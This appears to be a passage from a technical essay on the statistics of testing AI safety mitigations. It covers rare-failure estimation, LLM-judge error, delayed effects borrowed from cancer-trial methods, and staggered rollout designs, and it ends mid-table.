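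An evaluator can also get more evidence from a test that better separates unsafe systems from acceptable ones than from a larger test. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign in which attackers adapt their prompts as they go. The campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If it fails to break the system, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold, as much as they would after a clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts at a 0.1% baseline. But if the campaign would break an acceptable system 85% of the time, the same result raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send.

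Showing that one system's failure rate is below p takes about 3/p runs without a failure, while detecting a halving from p takes 47/p runs in each arm, about 30 times as many in total. A system can also fail the first test even when its true rate is below p. With a true rate of 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of completing the 2,995 runs without a failure needed to show that its rate is below 0.1%.

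If a model produces no failures in testing either before or after a mitigation, the test doesn't show that the mitigation worked. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs each with and without the fine-tuning typically produced no insecure code. These results put an upper limit on each version's failure rate but didn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped. Direct sampling needed a few hundred thousand runs to determine that.

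### Sampling failure-prone inputs

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in use, then giving each failure less weight. It works like Neyman allocation, but without a few fixed groups. If input z has probability P(z) in use and Q(z) in the test, its weight is P(z)/Q(z), and the estimated failure rate over N runs is

(1/N) × sum over failed runs of P(z) / Q(z)

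If an evaluator draws half the runs from the high-risk tenth of prompts in the two-group example, each high-risk failure counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each low-risk failure as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The expected estimate is 0.5 × 9.1% × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1% × 1.8 = 1%, the true rate. The estimate is unbiased as long as every input that can cause a failure has nonzero probability under Q.

The evaluator usually doesn't know which inputs are risky, but can use the cross-entropy method to learn this from failures. Kim and colleagues started by sampling uniformly from all versions of a templated mathematics problem, such as every combination of names and numbers. After each round they kept the failures, weighted them by P/Q, and moved the sampling distribution partway towards the values in those failures. After ten rounds they mixed the learned distribution with the original uniform one, which keeps any single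 weight from becoming very large.

The experiments covered three models on nine templates with about 100,000 versions each. Failures were highly concentrated. For gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on one template occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The method estimated failure rates of roughly 0.01% to 0.1%, with relative standard errors mostly around 1%. These rates are well above the 0.001% that "five nines" (99.999% reliability) implies. Compared with uniform sampling, the method needed up to 156 times fewer runs, but in some cases it saved none.

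The savings depended on majority voting. A failure was counted when the most common of several answers was wrong, so voting removed occasional errors and left the problems that a model consistently gets wrong. The 156-fold saving came from voting over 16 answers, and voting over four in the same case produced almost no saving. Kim and colleagues counted each vote as one run, although a vote over 16 answers requires 16 responses. The failure rate under voting also differs from the rate faced by a user who receives a single answer.

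The reason for this dependence lies in the sampling distribution that the cross-entropy method aims for, which is proportional to P(z) times the failure rate of z. If the method reached it exactly, the variance of one weighted run would be

p × s − p²

where p is the overall failure rate and s is the share of inputs that can fail at all. Ordinary sampling has variance p − p². In the two-group example every prompt can fail, so s is 1 and the method saves nothing. If 2% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never do, s is 0.02 and the variance is 99 times smaller. When most inputs fail occasionally, sampling in proportion to P(z) times the square root of the failure rate works better.

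### Making failures more common in the outputs

Other methods keep the prompt fixed and change the model so that it produces the rare output more often. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made a model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. They then weighted each harmful response by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the altered model's probability.

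On 313 harmful requests and five open models, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates near 0.01% from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights. The comparison left out requests that had produced no harmful response in 10,000 samples, so it did not test accuracy on the rarest failures. A precise estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to the rate for others. When another model reworded one request, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful responses rose from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15%.

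Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, mixed the next-word predictions of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose refusals had been disabled. They measured how often the mixtures complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the mixtures approached the original model, and they extended the trend to it. The 30-fold saving in runs applies to distinguishing requests that succeeded at least once in 100,000 runs from those that never did, which is easier than estimating their rates.

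The amplify-locate-estimate method of Reichherzer and colleagues reverses the fine-tuning itself. It has three steps.

1. Amplify. The fine-tuning changed the log-probability of each possible next token (a word or word fragment). The evaluator adds α times the opposite change to the base model. At α = −1 this gives the fine-tuned model, at 0 the base model, and at higher values a model that fails more often than either.
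2. Locate. The evaluator generates outputs at many values of α and measures how far each distribution has moved from the base model. This requires no labels, and it suggests where failures are common but have not yet levelled off.
3. Estimate. At that point the evaluator labels about 1,000 outputs. The share of failures gives the rate there, and the token probabilities of the failed outputs give the slope of the log failure rate. A straight line with that slope leads back to the base and fine-tuned models.

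Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to about 0.001%. On short pieces of code, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as importance sampling with a labelled pilot (14,300 compared with 56,100), but almost the same total number of outputs. The evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, and short coding tasks. The method also needs token probabilities from both versions, which a separate filter that blocks outputs doesn't supply.

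### Comparing two versions

To detect a halving of the failure rate with 80% power, an evaluator needs a relative standard error of about 16% on each rate. Kim and colleagues report far smaller errors. On problems from one template, they distinguished gpt-oss-20b's failure rate of 0.0254% from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rate of 0.0614%. They learned a separate sampling distribution for each model, and an evaluator could do the same before and after a mitigation.

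Using the old version's sampling distribution for both versions is risky, because the mitigation may move failures to inputs that it rarely samples. Suppose 2% of prompts fail half the time, and a mitigation fixes all of them but makes a different 2% fail just as often, so the failure rate is still 1%. If the evaluator takes 90% of the runs from the prompts that used to fail and 10% from the original distribution, only about two of 1,000 runs will use the newly failing prompts. The evaluator then has a 37% chance of observing no failures and concluding that the mitigation eliminated the problem. The estimate is unbiased only because repeats of the study would sometimes greatly overstate the rate.

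If half the runs come from the original distribution, that chance falls below 1%. This protection sacrifices fairly little efficiency. When Kim and colleagues raised the share from 10% to 50%, a 16-fold saving fell to 14-fold and a 156-fold saving to 83-fold. It is safer to learn a sampling distribution from each version and draw from a mixture of these two and the original. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) give the weight for such a mixture as P(z) divided by the average of the component probabilities, weighted by each component's share of the runs. They tested the approach on a small model that writes children's stories, so the approach has no track record on safety failures.

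The same problem affects methods that alter the outputs. A comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives an example in which the altered model often calls users "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". If the original model uses "buffoon" ten times as often as "numbskull", an estimate based on the altered model misses most of the insults.

Reichherzer and colleagues observed this on a coding task where further fine-tuning cut the failure rate from 0.39% to 0.012%, a 33-fold reduction. None of the later version's known failures were among the amplified model's failures. Importance sampling from the amplified model overstated the reduction about a hundredfold, and the straight-line estimate overstated it about fourfold. On another task, the amplified model's failures covered nearly all of those in both versions, and importance sampling was within about 20% of the true reduction. An evaluator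 can't calculate this coverage in advance, because doing so requires the rare failures that the method is meant to avoid collecting.

The straight-line estimate also can't establish that fine-tuning reduced the failure rate. The estimated ratio of the base model's failure rate to the fine-tuned model's depends only on the slope, and the published procedure gives a result only when the slope is positive, so every reported result shows a reduction. The method can estimate how large a reduction is, but to establish that there was one, the evaluator needs direct counts or importance sampling that covers the failures of both versions.

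### Forecasting from a small test

A developer may instead want to know how likely the worst prompt is to produce a harmful output once millions of people use the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) measured the probability of a harmful output on each test prompt, even when sampling from that prompt had produced none. They converted each probability q to a score, −log(−log q). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score fell roughly linearly as the score rose, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to higher ones.

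Forecasts of the worst case among 90,000 prompts, made from 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value for 86% of the misuse tests. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution.

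Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later found that the forecasts underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. A failure was a response that began with an offensive word. One possible cause, which they derive mathematically, is a kind of prompt so rare that the test is likely to miss it. If one prompt in 10,000 is of that kind, a test of 900 has a 91% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. They propose fine-tuning the model until its worst cases follow the line, which reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

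Angell and colleagues addressed a different limitation by using importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful response rather than the probability of one fixed sentence. Their forecasts for unseen prompts were accurate, but they extrapolated much less far, from 30% of a prompt set to the other 70%.

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues are too inaccurate to detect a halving of the failure rate. Across all of their test sizes, the average error for the worst prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude, while a halving is a change of only 0.3 orders of magnitude. They also used the forecasts to choose which of two models would find the more effective attack on a fixed budget. The choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true probabilities differed more than a hundredfold.

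### Errors by the grader

So far every run has had a correct label. In most safety tests another language model, the judge, decides whether a response is a failure. *Noisy but Valid* relates the two rates through the judge's true positive rate (the share of real failures it flags) and false positive rate (the share of good outputs it flags):

observed rate = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true rate

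*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this relation to adjust the threshold in a safety test. Suppose the judge catches every failure but also flags 1% of good outputs. In the running example, the observed rates are then 1.99% and 1.495%, so a true reduction of 50% looks like one of 25%. The sample-size formula gives

7.85 × (0.0195 + 0.0147) / 0.00495² ≈ 11,000 runs per arm

This is more than twice the original 4,670. Missed failures add less to the required sample size. A judge that misses a fifth of the failures but flags no good outputs raises it to about 5,850.

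False positives matter even more when failures are rare. At a baseline of 0.1%, the same 1% false positive rate raises the sample from 47,050 to about 680,000 runs per arm. Most flagged outputs are then false positives, and a tenfold drop in the baseline multiplies the sample by nearly a hundred instead of ten. The two studies that measured the lowest rates avoided this because Kim and colleagues had the correct answers to their problems, and Reichherzer and colleagues checked code with a parser or executable tests.

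An evaluator can correct the observed failure rate using a sample of outputs that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this because the uncorrected rate is generally biased. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small human-labelled set with a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. At a 1% failure rate, however, a human-labelled set of 500 outputs contains about five failures, too few to measure the judge's true positive rate well.

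If the judge has the same error rates in both arms, its errors make a real difference harder to detect but don't create a false one. But a mitigation can change those error rates because it changes the outputs. Suppose a mitigation prevents no failures but makes good responses plainer, and the judge's false positive rate falls from 1.5% to 1% as a result. The measured failure rate will then fall by about half a percentage point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the main risk of using one calibration for two models. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that a judge's error rates on one agent can't in general be applied to another.

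Having people review every flagged output, without knowing which version produced it, removes the false positives in both arms. With 4,670 runs per arm and a 1% false positive rate, that means reviewing about 163 outputs, which is probably cheaper than another 12,600 runs. Reviewing only flagged outputs doesn't reveal failures the judge missed. If the judge catches every failure of the old version but only half of the new version's, a useless mitigation will appear to halve the failure rate. At a true rate of 1%, about one in 200 unflagged outputs from the new version would then be a failure. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to read about 600 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

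## Mitigations that take effect late or at different times

The calculations so far assume that a mitigation works from the first run in its arm. In a laboratory test, the evaluator can guarantee this by choosing which version answers each prompt. In a live system, the mitigation may take effect weeks after launch, and the runs before then add noise without showing any effect.

A mitigation can take effect late for ordinary reasons. Developers often release a change gradually, perhaps to 5% of traffic at first and to the rest over several weeks. Some customers pin an older model version so that their products keep behaving the same way, and a system that stores and reuses responses will keep serving old ones. A team may launch a safety filter with a loose threshold and tighten it after seeing how many harmless requests it blocks. Users also need time to adapt, so a warning that asks them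 to check an agent's plan prevents failures only once they are in the habit of checking. Adaptation can also weaken a mitigation, as when attackers find a way around a filter.

### How a delay dilutes the effect

Suppose the evaluator splits traffic at random into two parallel groups, and the mitigation does nothing for a fraction L of the observation window. If runs arrive at a steady rate, the average failure rate in the mitigated arm is L × p₁ + (1 − L) × p₂, so the average reduction is

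p₁ − [L × p₁ + (1 − L) × p₂] = (1 − L) × (p₁ − p₂)

The sample-size formula divides by the square of the reduction, so the required sample grows by roughly 1/(1 − L)². The true growth is slightly larger, because the mitigated arm's results vary more. In the running example with L = 1/4, the average rates are 1% and 0.625%, and

7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.00621) / 0.00375² ≈ 9,000 runs per arm

An evaluator who knows when the mitigation takes effect can discard the earlier runs from both arms. The study then needs 4,670 runs per arm after that point, or 4,670 / (1 − L) per arm including the discarded runs.

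| Share of the window before onset (L) | Runs per arm, analysing everything | Runs per arm collected, discarding the early period | Power with 4,670 runs per arm, analysing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,670 | 4,670 | 80% |
| 1/4 | 9,000 | 6,200 | 52% |
| 1/2 | 21,800 | 9,300 | 25% |
| 3/4 | 93,300 | 18,700 | about 10% |

If it costs more to judge runs than to collect them, the evaluator can judge only the runs from after the mitigation takes effect. The delay then makes the evaluation take longer but adds almost nothing to its cost.

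When a mitigation takes effect late, collecting runs faster shortens the study less than one might expect. Suppose each arm receives 1,000 runs a week and the delay lasts three weeks. The study takes 4.7 weeks without the delay, 7.7 weeks if the evaluator discards the runs from the delay, and about 10.3 weeks if the analysis includes them. Doubling the traffic shortens the 10.3-week study to about 7.5 weeks but raises the number of runs per arm from 10,300 to 14,900, because a larger share of them falls within the delay.

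Discarding early runs also requires a reasonable guess at when the mitigation takes effect. When L is 1/4, an evaluator who discards only the first eighth of the window needs about 7,600 runs per arm. Discarding the first half raises this to 9,300, slightly more than discarding nothing would require.

The full window gives the average benefit since launch, while the later period gives the benefit once the mitigation has taken effect. A mitigation could also cause extra failures while it is being introduced, so the evaluator should report the discarded period separately.

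### Gradual onset

A gradual release has no single onset. Let g(t) be the share of the full effect present at time t, and let the analysis give runs at that time a weight w(t). If the variance of a run stays about constant, the required sample is proportional to

(average of w²) / (average of w × g)²

The required sample size is smallest when w is proportional to g, and it then grows by a factor of 1/(average of g²). For a sudden onset, g is 0 and then 1, so the best weighting discards the runs before the onset and weights the rest equally.

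When a mitigation takes effect gradually, discarding the early runs can be a poor choice. Suppose the effect grows steadily from zero to its full size over the first half of the window. The average effect is then three quarters of the full effect, so analysing all the runs requires about 9,000 per arm. Discarding the first half requires 9,300, while weighting each run by the expected share of the effect requires about 7,150.

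### Onset that differs between deployments

The same steady growth appears when the mitigation takes effect suddenly in each deployment but on different dates. If those dates are spread evenly between the launch and the middle of the window, the share of deployments where the mitigation is working rises steadily from zero to one over that period. The evaluator's options then depend on whether anyone logged the dates.

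| Information and analysis | Runs per arm collected |
|---|---|
| Dates logged; each deployment's earlier runs dropped, and control runs weighted to match the remaining runs week by week | 5,800 |
| Only the spread of dates known; runs weighted by the expected share of deployments past onset | 7,150 |
| Nothing known; all runs analysed equally | 9,000 |
| Only the last possible date known; all earlier runs dropped | 9,300 |

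These figures assume that the deployments have the same failure rates. *Designing cancer immunotherapy trials with random treatment time-lag effect* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2018) develops a test for delays that vary between patients. The test was much more efficient than one that ignores the delay, and more robust to wrong assumptions about the delay than one that assumes a fixed length. The accompanying software, *DelayedEffect.Design* (Xu, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), calculates power and sample size for both varying and fixed delays.

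Logged dates can mislead when they are related to risk. Suppose the high-risk tenth of customers, who produce 91% of failures, all keep the old version throughout the study. If the evaluator drops their runs from the mitigated arm but keeps similar customers in the control arm, a useless mitigation will appear to cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. Keeping every deployment in its assigned group, known in trials as intention-to-treat analysis, prevents this. So does using a start date fixed in advance for both arms.

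That rule removes the bias but not the dilution. The customers who keep the old version account for only 10% of the runs but 91% of the failures, so L in the dilution formula is effectively 0.91. When risk varies, L has to be the share of expected failures that the mitigation misses, which may differ greatly from the share of time or traffic.

Varying onset also makes deployments differ from one another. If δ is the average full reduction and τ is its standard deviation between deployments, and onset is unrelated to the size of the effect, the variance of the reductions observed over the window is

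(average of (1 − L)²) × τ² + δ² × (variance of L)

The second term remains even if the mitigation eventually works equally well everywhere. It adds a standard deviation of only 0.07 percentage points when onsets are spread over the first half of the window. If a quarter of deployments keep the old version throughout and the rest switch immediately, the average L is still 1/4, but the standard deviation rises to 0.22 points. With 1,000 runs per deployment, this increases the required sample size from 9,000 to about 11,600 runs per arm, even if all deployments have the same baseline. If the mitigation arm had only five deployments, there would be a 10% chance that most of them never received the mitigation.

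### Delayed effects in cancer trials

Medical statisticians have studied this problem because drugs that stimulate the immune system often take months to help cancer patients. Trials of these drugs usually measure the time until an event such as death. The hazard is the rate of events among people who have not yet had one, and the hazard ratio is the treatment group's hazard divided by the control group's.

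The standard analysis is the log-rank test. Each time an event occurs, the test compares the number of events in one group with the number expected if both groups had the same hazard. If 60 of the 100 people still at risk are in the control group, for example, the expected number of control events is 0.6 for each event. With O for the observed number, E for the expected number and V for the variance, the general statistic is

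Z = [sum of w × (O − E)] / √[sum of w² × V]

The ordinary log-rank test sets every weight w to 1. This is the most powerful choice when the hazard ratio is constant, but when the treatment takes effect late, the sum includes early events that carry no information about its effect.

Chen (2013), in *Statistical issues and challenges in immuno-oncology*, simulated a trial with 512 events and 90% power to detect a hazard ratio of 0.75. A three-month delay in the treatment's effect cut the power to 70%. The dilution formula gives the same loss if about 23% of the events occur during the delay. The delay did more damage at a planned check halfway through, where the chance of stopping early for clear benefit fell from 25% to 6% and the chance of wrongly abandoning the treatment rose from 1% to 8%. Early checks of an AI mitigation carry the same risk, since a delay lasting a quarter of the study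 covers half of the data collected by the halfway point.

The number of events during the delay depends on the baseline hazard as well as the length of the delay. *Impact of a non-constant baseline hazard on detection of time-dependent treatment effects* (Jachno, Heritier and Wolfe, 2021) reports simulations of a trial planned for 80% power, with about 202 events, a hazard ratio of 0.67 and 50 months of follow-up. The simulations combined delays of 1, 3 and 10 months with baseline hazards that fell, stayed constant or rose, with 2,000 datasets for each combination.

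| Delay | Events during the delay: falling hazard | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 months | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| 10 months | 71% | 65% | 60% |

A ten-month delay covered only a fifth of the follow-up period but contained most of the events. With these shares as L and a constant hazard, the dilution formula gives power of about 71%, 55% and 16% for the three delays. For the three-month delay, it gives about 46% with the falling hazard and 60% with the rising one. In the simulations too, power dropped even with a one-month delay, and the shape of the hazard mattered most at three months. An AI system would have a similar problem if attackers were most active just after a release, before the mitigation had taken effect.

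Ristl, Ballarini and colleagues (2020), in *Delayed treatment effects, treatment switching and heterogeneous patient populations*, combined a delayed treatment effect with differences between patients. The trial in their main example had 616 patients, with twice as many in the treatment group as in the control group, and ended after 190 deaths. They simulated each scenario 50,000 times with a one-sided false-positive rate of 2.5%. The second to fifth rows of the table build on one another.

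| Scenario | Log-rank test | Late-weighted test | Maximum of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard ratio | 93.0% | 82.4% | 91.8% |
| Treatment also slows disease progression | 90.9% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| Two-month delay added | 78.8% | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Extra benefit for half the patients added | 78.1% | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| A third of control patients switch to the treatment after progression | 65.3% | 79.8% | 77.1% |
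| Separate scenario: most patients in both groups switch to another effective drug after progression | 80.9% | 57.5% | 78.1% |

Adding the two-month delay lowered the log-rank test's power by 12 percentage points. The extra benefit for half the patients, whose disease no longer progressed, did not restore the lost power. That benefit built up over time, so it helped the late-weighted test more than the log-rank test. Every test lost power when control patients switched to the treatment, as would happen in an AI study if customers in the control arm upgraded on their own.

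The survival curves looked similar across the scenarios, so an analyst would struggle to tell from one trial whether a delay, a subgroup or switching had caused the pattern. In further simulations with a 100-day delay and a fixed number of events, recruiting patients faster reduced power because more of the events came early.

### Weighted and maximum-type tests

The late-weighted test in the table uses w = 1 − S, where S is the share of all participants who have not yet had an event. The weight starts at zero and grows as events accumulate. This raises power when the effect comes late but lowers it when the effect is constant or fades.

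A maximum-type test calculates several differently weighted statistics, keeps the largest, and uses a stricter threshold to allow for the extra chances of a false positive. The statistics are highly correlated because they come from the same events, so the threshold rises only a little. Magirr and Öhrn (2024) reanalysed a lung-cancer trial in *Robust modestly weighted log-rank tests*, where combining two tests with a correlation of 0.97 raised the threshold from 1.96 to 2.04. In Ristl and colleagues' results, the maximum test was always within four points of the best single test.

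In the running example, the evaluator can use a similar test that compares the arms on all the data, the last three quarters, the last half and the last quarter, then keeps the largest statistic. A threshold of 2.36 holds the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The test needs at most about 6,100 runs per arm with no delay, 8,100 with L = 1/4 and 12,200 with L = 1/2. It is a reasonable choice when the onset is unknown, because it needs up to 31% more runs if there is no delay but saves at least 44% if the delay lasts half the window.

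Weighting late events heavily can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. Magirr and Öhrn simulated trials in which only a minority of patients have an event, which are closer to rare AI failures than most cancer trials are. In one scenario, the treatment raised the hazard for the first four months, and survival under treatment was never better than in the control group. A test with weights of √(1 − S) still favoured the treatment in 15.4% of trials, and a maximum-type test that included it did so in 12.7%, compared with an intended limit of 2.5%. This happened because the control group had more of its events later, when they counted for more.

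Their modestly weighted test avoids this by starting the weights at 1 and never letting them exceed 2. With a six-month delay and frequent events, it had 88% power, compared with 79% for the log-rank test. With rare events, the figures were 80% and 79%. Until it reaches its limit, the weight is 1/S, where S is the share of patients still event-free. When about 85% of patients never have an event, the weight cannot rise above about 1.2. Tests weighted this way therefore add little power when failures are rare, unless the weights are steep enough to risk rewarding early harm.

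### Choosing weights after seeing the data

All of these tests require the evaluator to choose the weights in advance. Someone who tried the four starting points in the running example and reported the smallest p-value, without correcting for multiple tests, would have a false-positive rate of about 13%. *The Inverse Log-Rank Test* (Efird, 2023) compares several tests on data from 157 lung-cancer patients whose survival curves separated after two months. A standard maximum-type test gave a p-value of 0.071, a test with gently rising weights gave 0.029, and one that heavily favoured late events gave 0.015. An analyst who chose among them after seeing the results could make the evidence look considerably stronger or weaker.

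RAPS's *FDA proposes guidance on using overall survival* quotes draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that asks drug companies to plan in advance if they expect the hazard ratio to change. For an AI mitigation, the plan should give the expected onset, the weights or cut-off, and what will count as evidence of onset, such as the date when 90% of traffic uses the new version. A cut-off based on version logs is much safer than one based on failure counts, because the logs don't show whether the mitigation worked.

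### Estimating an unknown onset

Without logs, an evaluator can try to infer from the failures when the mitigation took effect. A change-point method fits one constant rate before a candidate date and another after it, repeats this for many dates, and picks the date that makes the data most likely. Since some date will always fit best, the evaluator also needs to test whether any change occurred. *A change point-based analysis procedure for improving the success rate of decision-making* (Xie and Lu, 2023) does this by simulating 1,000 datasets with no change and checking whether the improvement in fit for the real data is unusually large.

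They applied the method to the halfway problem that Chen described. They simulated trials of 300 patients, with an interim check after 174 of the 260 deaths required for the final analysis. A trial counted as promising if its projected chance of success at the check exceeded 90%. When the treatment had a large effect after a five-month delay, 58% of trials looked unpromising at the check but were significant at the end. Change-point methods reduced this to 17–24%. With a smaller later effect, they reduced it from 43% to 27–30%, but the share of trials that looked promising and ended without a significant result rose from 0.2% to as much as 4.2%.

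Locating the change precisely takes many events. In single-group simulations where the hazard fell by a third, the standard likelihood method was almost exact only with more than 500 events. A halving would need fewer events because it is a larger change, but the mitigated arm of the running example has only about 56 failures with L = 1/4 and 9,000 runs. The estimated date would be too uncertain to use as a cut-off.

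A change in the mitigated arm may also have another cause, such as a shift in traffic, so the evaluator should check whether the control arm changed at the same time. Undated changes in live systems are even harder to interpret without a control arm.

Another approach is to search for the onset that gives the largest difference between the arms. Zhang, Datta and Qiu, in *Comparing Two Hazard Curves When There Is a Treatment Time-Lag Effect*, maximise a weighted log-rank statistic over both the length of the delay and the shape of the weights. When the treatment has no effect, the distribution of this statistic has two peaks, one on each side of zero, rather than being normal. The usual threshold of 1.96 is therefore wrong, so they calculate p-values by resampling the data. Their test had the highest power in nearly all of their simulations. However, those simulations had 100 to 200 participants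 per group, and events were far more common than they would be at a 1% failure rate.

### Applying these methods to repeated failures

An evaluator should count all the failures in each period, because a deployed AI system can fail thousands of times. Standard survival methods suit events like death, which can happen to a patient only once, and applying them here would mean recording only the time until each deployment's first failure. With 1,000 runs a week and a 1% failure rate, the first failure would come after about 100 runs on average, or less than a day. If the mitigation began to work a week after launch, almost every deployment would already have had its only recorded event, and the log-rank test would have practically no power.

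Delayed effects are in some ways easier to handle in AI deployments than in clinical trials, because a deployment can fail repeatedly. In a trial, patients leave the risk group when they have the event, so events become less frequent even at a constant hazard. A deployment keeps running after it fails, so if traffic and risk are steady, the fraction of failures that occur during the delay equals the fraction of time the delay takes up. The evaluator can also wait until the mitigation takes effect before judging any runs, whereas a patient who dies during the delay can't be studied afterward.

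The main complication is that failures in one deployment are related. The ordinary log-rank test calculates variance on the assumption that participants are independent, so entering each failure as a separate participant would make the result look too certain. If the evaluator has assigned whole deployments at random, a permutation test avoids this problem. The evaluator reshuffles the assignments many times, recalculates the weighted difference each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed difference. If every control deployment is given a matching start date, the weights can follow exposure time, which is the time since each deployment received the mitigation.

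## Randomised staggered rollouts

A permutation test is valid only if the evaluator randomised which deployments received the mitigation, and when. Evaluators can do this in a live system in three main ways. In a parallel design, a randomly chosen half of the deployments receive the mitigation and the rest go without it until the study ends. In a stepped-wedge design, every deployment starts without the mitigation, and groups of deployments receive it at different, randomly assigned times until all have it. In a switchback design, the evaluator turns the mitigation on and off at random within each deployment.

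Randomising individual requests within each deployment is usually simpler and more powerful than a staggered rollout, if the evaluator can do it. It fails when requests in the two arms affect each other. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a new pricing algorithm on some of a city's drivers. Those drivers change their behaviour, which affects the drivers still on the old algorithm, so comparing the two groups gives a biased answer. An AI study has the same problem if attackers share prompts that work, or if both arms use the same team of human reviewers.

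### How many deployments each design needs

Let V be the variance of a deployment's observed failure rate in one period around its own true rate, and let B be the variance of the true rates between deployments. Suppose N deployments take part for four periods, and the mitigation immediately lowers every deployment's failure rate by the same amount. The estimated reduction then has variance

parallel: (V + 4B) / N

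stepped-wedge with three groups: 9V(V + 4B) / [N(4V + 10B)]

switchback: V / N

Differences between deployments add noise to the parallel design, while a switchback cancels them, as pairing does. A stepped-wedge study compares deployments both with each other and with themselves over time. No deployment has the mitigation in the first period and all of them have it in the last, so only the two middle periods allow a simultaneous comparison of deployments with and without it.

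The table applies these formulas to the running example, with 100 runs per deployment in each period.

| Standard deviation of baselines between deployments | Parallel | Stepped-wedge | Switchback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 deployments | 53 | 24 |
| 0.6 points | 70 | 70 | 24 |
| 1.2 points | 210 | 79 | 24 |

Measuring both arms of the parallel study for one period before launch and three periods after would cut the required number from 210 to about 93. The switchback figures depend on the effect ending as soon as the mitigation is turned off. They also rise if the mitigation halves every rate instead of subtracting the same half point, because the reductions then differ between deployments. In that case, the switchback in the last row would need about 35.

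### A parallel rollout with an induction period

AI Consult uses the language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The outcome was the clinicians' errors, as judged by independent physicians. The study did not measure how often the AI failed, but a developer could use the same design to test an AI mitigation.

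The rollout had an induction period from 30 January to 28 February 2025 and a main period from 1 March to 18 April. Clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it during induction and 12.7% fewer in the main period. For diagnostic errors, the reductions were 6.4% and 16.0%. The evidence that the tool's effect grew is weaker than it appears from these figures. Based on the published confidence intervals, the two treatment results are about 1.8 standard errors apart, just short of significance, and the reduction in test-ordering errors was larger during induction than in the main period.

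The cause of any growth is also unclear. All the clinicians with access started at the same time, so calendar time and exposure time increased together. By March they had a month of practice, but Penda had also fixed a problem that made the tool slow and had started coaching clinicians to use it. Staggered starts could have separated the effect of practice, which depends on exposure time, from the effect of a software fix that reached everyone at once.

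For clinicians without access, the tool ran in a shadow mode that logged its warnings without showing them. A similar shadow mode could greatly reduce the number of runs that need judging in an AI study. Suppose a filter would flag 5% of runs and those runs contain half of all failures. The failure rate among flagged runs is 10% without the filter and zero with it. By the usual formula, it would be enough to judge about 70 flagged runs per arm, which would take about 1,400 runs per arm to collect.

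This shortcut works only if the mitigation doesn't change which runs the filter flags. At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red alert, the most serious kind, fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before it caught them. The flagged visits in the two groups were no longer comparable, so the larger reduction that Korom and colleagues report for such visits is hard to interpret.

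Penda's study could detect modest reductions because errors were common. The published results imply that about 57% of visits without the tool involved a treatment error. At that baseline, detecting a 12.7% relative reduction takes about 750 visits per arm, ignoring clustering. At a 1% baseline, detecting the same relative reduction would take about 90,000 runs per arm.

Bad patient outcomes were much rarer. A later randomised trial of nearly 10,000 patient encounters found 23% fewer treatment failures, such as deaths or unresolved symptoms, but the difference was not statistically significant. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes a co-author's estimate that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

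### Calendar time and exposure time

In a stepped-wedge study, calendar time and exposure time differ. The columns of the table below show calendar time. The first number in each cell is the exposure time in periods, where 0 means the group doesn't have the mitigation yet. The percentage is the true failure rate if the mitigation does nothing in its first period, lowers the rate by 0.25 percentage points in its second and lowers it by 0.5 points in its third.

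| Group of deployments | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
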